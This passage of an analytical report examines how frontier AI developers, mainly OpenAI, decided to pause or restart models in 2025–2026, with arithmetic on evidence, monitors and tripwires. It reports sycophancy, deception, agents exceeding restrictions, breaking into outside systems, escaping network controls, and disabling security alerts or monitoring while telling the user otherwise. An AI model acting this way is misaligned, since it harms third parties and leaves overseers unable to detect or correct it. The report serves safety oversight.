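A safe record also counts for less when the environment changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raised confidence in the safety claim from 0.844 to 0.899, where it levelled off. The exact figures may be too high, because the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives 0.827 rather than 0.844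 for the same beliefs without the winter record, and a worst-case figure can't be higher than that.

The use of a system with a short record can be extended in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft. A thousand test flights can't show that an aircraft type will be safe over tens of millions of flights, but they may be enough to justify flying a small fleet for six months, and those flights then add evidence for flying a larger one. The arithmetic is similar for an AI agent. With a uniform prior, 1,000 clean runs give a 91 percent chance that the next 100 will all be clean, but only a 50 percent chance that the next 1,000 will be.

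The aircraft keeps the same design while its record grows, but an AI product may change every few weeks. An operator with 1,000 runs a week and a new version every two weeks never gets more than 2,000 runs of any one version, so the upper bound on the harm rate can't fall below 0.15 percent. The operator can remeasure the monitor's false-alarm rate much faster. If that rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent after an update, the first 1,000 runs will produce about 20 false alarms instead of 10. To find out whether the monitor still catches harmful runs, the operator has to stage some for each new version.

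## What rules have frontier AI developers used, and what happened?

Frontier AI developers have little evidence for deciding when to stop a model. OpenAI has published several accounts of pausing or withdrawing its models. The earliest is about a ChatGPT update.

### Good scores against testers' unease

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

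According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results looked good both in automated tests before release and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the users had liked it.

The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' unease, because users are likely to give good ratings to a model that flatters them. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of feedback OpenAI had also used to train the update. Suppose one update in five has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of flawed updates and 20 percent of sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a flaw from 20 to 43 percent. If flattering updates pass the A/B test as often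 as sound ones, a good result doesn't change that probability. Under the single-decision formula, OpenAI should then hold the update back if releasing a flawed one is more than about 1.3 times as bad as delaying a sound one.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem, and about five to withdraw the model fully. The rollback was a case-by-case judgement rather than a response to a fixed limit.

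Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The commitment sets no threshold for how many testers have to object, or how strongly.

### Watching a whole sequence of actions

A model that works alone for hours or days can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a model. During limited internal use, it sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. In one case it posted results on a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company had no specific rule for it and made a case-by-case judgement to pause access. The post doesn't date the incidents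 or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. A false alarm may delay the work by only a few minutes, which justifies pausing on weak evidence. The drawback is that the user checking the alarm also wants the task finished.

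OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because OpenAI had used observed failures to develop its new evaluations and safeguards, so the replay partly tested them on problems they were built to handle. The set was also small. If the monitor had caught all of 20 serious incidents, for example, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would still be 14 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objects that OpenAI seems to have accepted that its models will try to get around their restrictions. If so, a monitor built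 from past incidents has to cope with models that keep looking for new ways to do this.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's next trigger came from a written policy. The company first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
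- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. It imposed stricter security controls and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown and that the company had informed the US government.

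This is a precautionary rule attached to a capability threshold. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, since no finite set of tests can completely rule out a capability. But OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level, so the rule must depend on how likely the Critical level seems. OpenAI has not published a probability at which the rule would apply.

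The caution proved justified in this case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. In expert assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have imposed the stricter controls 25 days later. One confirmed case isn't enough to estimate how often the rule would restrict a model that is less dangerous than feared.

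A separate pause overlapped with this one. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that product work, most deployment and most research continued.

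Anthropic took a different public position, which amounted to a conditional rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In a post of 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause, this one covered only the riskiest activities.

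Competition can raise the threshold for pausing. According to eWeek, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that a company that slows down voluntarily worsens its position in the race. In the single-decision formula, falling behind competitors adds to the loss from a false alarm. Much of the loss from a miss falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

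### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

On 18 August, OpenAI also described a tripwire for its training runs and evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must pause the run or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, as Forlini (2026) also reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

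The rule requires teams to pause unless they are sure the alarm is false, even if they think it probably is. If they still see a 10 percent chance of a real breach when the time is up, the single-decision formula supports a pause as long as missing a breach is more than nine times as bad as pausing a run unnecessarily. That seems likely, since the team can restart a paused run but can't undo an attack on another company.

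OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It warns that a similar monitor in the released version of Astra may sometimes interrupt legitimate work. None of its posts from July to September gives the number of alerts or the share that were false, and the human workload depends on both. Ten false alarms a day, for example, would take 15 hours of staff time if each occupied three people for the full half hour.

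A month later, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to have no live internet access reached an outside chatbot service through a gap in the network controls. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, states that the monitor detected the incident about 15 minutes later and a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes after that, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone eventually stopped it by hand.

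The response therefore took about ten times as long as the detection. A detector twice as fast would have saved seven or eight minutes. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert and the 30 minutes ran from the start of the review, stopping on time would have saved about two hours.

Mediafax reports that OpenAI found earlier incidents in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitor had underrated the seriousness of some of them. In some cases, reviews treated an attempt as a failure because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, although its requests had gone out. A tripwire has to specify which event counts, and it is easier to check whether an agent contacted an outside service than whether it succeeded.

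Without an alert, detection can take weeks. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government 30 days after that.

### When an assumption fails

OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It explained the wider pause by citing its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

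OpenAI says, in a statement quoted by Press Trust of India, that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. The monitor did detect this attempt, but its low ratings of earlier incidents cast doubt on the second assumption too. Most of the time was lost after detection, a stage that neither assumption covered.

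A safety case can thus supply a tripwire for each of its assumptions. Developers can use these tripwires without estimating the probability of harm, but only for assumptions that someone has written down and can check. The safety case also helps developers decide how widely to pause. If the same network controls protect many training runs, a gap in those controls is a reason to stop all of the runs, even if only one agent has misbehaved.

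OpenAI's decision to extend the pause still involved judgement, and accounts of its cause differ. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the decision to incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before. Both explanations could be true, because a series of incidents can make a company less willing to tolerate another.

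### A launch held back

In September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the model had reportedly shown more deception in internal tests than its predecessors. The cancellation fits the 2025 commitment to block launches over deception. According to an OpenAI policy statement, the company had also introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use. But no published limit on deception is known to have triggered the cancellation, so the decision is best classed as a case-by-case judgement that drew on test results.

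If the rule was that a new model must not be more deceptive than the last, it could miss a gradual increase. Suppose the rate of deceptive answers starts at 2 percent and rises by a fifth with each new version. A test with 1,000 cases per version could not reliably detect any single rise, but after ten rises the rate would be about six times as high. A fixed limit, such as 3 percent, would catch the trend within a few versions.

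### How the triggers compare

None of these decisions relied on a published probability of harm. OpenAI has described its rules in terms of events, capability levels and staff judgement, though the detectors inside its monitors may well produce probabilities.

| Case | Signal | Type of rule | Did the rule exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Early usage and internal signals | Case-by-case judgement | No |
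| Long-horizon model, by July 2026 | Unwanted actions in internal use | Case-by-case judgement | No specific rule |
| Pause after Hugging Face, July 2026 | An attack by OpenAI's agents | Case-by-case judgement | Only a general policy |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Test results and expert assessments | Precautionary rule on a capability threshold | Yes, since 2023 |
| Training run, 20 September 2026 | An agent reached an outside service | Tripwire, with a manual stop | Yes, but the automatic stop failed |
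| Wider pause, September 2026 | A failed assumption in the safety case | Tripwire plus judgement | The assumption did, the scope of the pause was new |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Reported deception in internal tests | Case-by-case judgement | A general commitment since 2025 |

eWeek cites Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, who considers OpenAI's slowdown in August broadly consistent with its published framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision more loosely. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote that the company had always intended to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety.

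The published policies name committees for such decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists them for three developers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to company leadership and a board committee. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. In its posts on the pauses, OpenAI identifies the responsible teams for the 30-minute rule but otherwise writes only that "we" decided.

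### Incidents that led to no pause

These cases can't show how good the rules are, because most come from the developer and most describe times it acted. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an incident that OpenAI did not disclose while it was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. At the time, the company was working on a framework for deciding which incidents to disclose.

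By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Since the company has announced only a few pauses, most of these incidents probably didn't lead to one at the time. Some may have been too minor to justify a pause. An outsider would need a list of all incidents, with the severity of each and the response to it, to count the misses, and would also need the alerts that staff dismissed to count the false alarms.

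There is also no record of what another rule would have done. The closest evidence is OpenAI's own retrospective testing. OpenAI replayed the long-horizon model's failures with new safeguards, and it concluded from tests that the safeguards already in its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It acknowledges that it had not monitored every training run and evaluation that used tools. On this account, the main problem in July was that existing safeguards did not cover all of the company's activities, and a better alarm threshold would not have helped where there was no monitor.

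### What has to happen before work resumes

A rule for stopping also needs a rule for restarting, or the decision to resume will depend on how much the pause is costing the developer. The published frameworks contain only a general rule for restarting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies set conditions for halting work if safeguards are insufficient, which implies that work can resume once they are sufficient. The policies also allow for later changes, and a company that can change the conditions during a pause is less bound by them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework in August, while part of its training was still on hold. The 2025 version of that framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without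 comparable safeguards.

These policies also vary in what they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Many of the 2026 incidents occurred during internal training and testing.

OpenAI's actual conditions for restarting became more specific over the year:

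- **July.** OpenAI restored the long-horizon model after the replay test, in which the safeguards missed only low-severity actions.
- **August.** Each research activity could resume once it met the new security requirements. For its largest training run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs.
- **September.** OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap in the network controls, and to test the system further by attacking it. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

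The September conditions are the easiest to check because they specify a particular fault and kind of test, but they don't specify how much testing is enough. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the tests, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses found in the tests and resumed training on 1 October.

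Finding several weaknesses is a reason to suspect that there are more. A stricter rule would require a fixed amount of further testing with no new escapes. For example, if 300 independent attempts after the last repair all failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate of such attempts would be 1 percent. OpenAI reported only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors.

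The 11 days appear to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so that pause may have lasted only about six days.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. The Straits Times reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

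Two incidents followed within a week of the restart. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring from a program it was working on and told the user it had not. Both agents were doing ordinary coding tasks inside the company. OpenAI disclosed the incidents on 20 October and promised additional reviews and stricter requirements, but had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

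Astra had done well in tests before its release. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of tests. The October incident involved a different kind of misbehaviour from the one this simulation tested under pressure. The published conditions for restarting in September also covered internet access, not whether agents would leave the monitor switched on.

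If an agent disables a monitor, the team sees no alarms, just as it would if the monitor were working and had found nothing wrong. One remedy is to send a harmless test event through the monitor every hour and treat a missing alert as an alarm. The team would then discover that the monitor was disabled half an hour after it happened, on average, as long as the agent can't fake the test alert.
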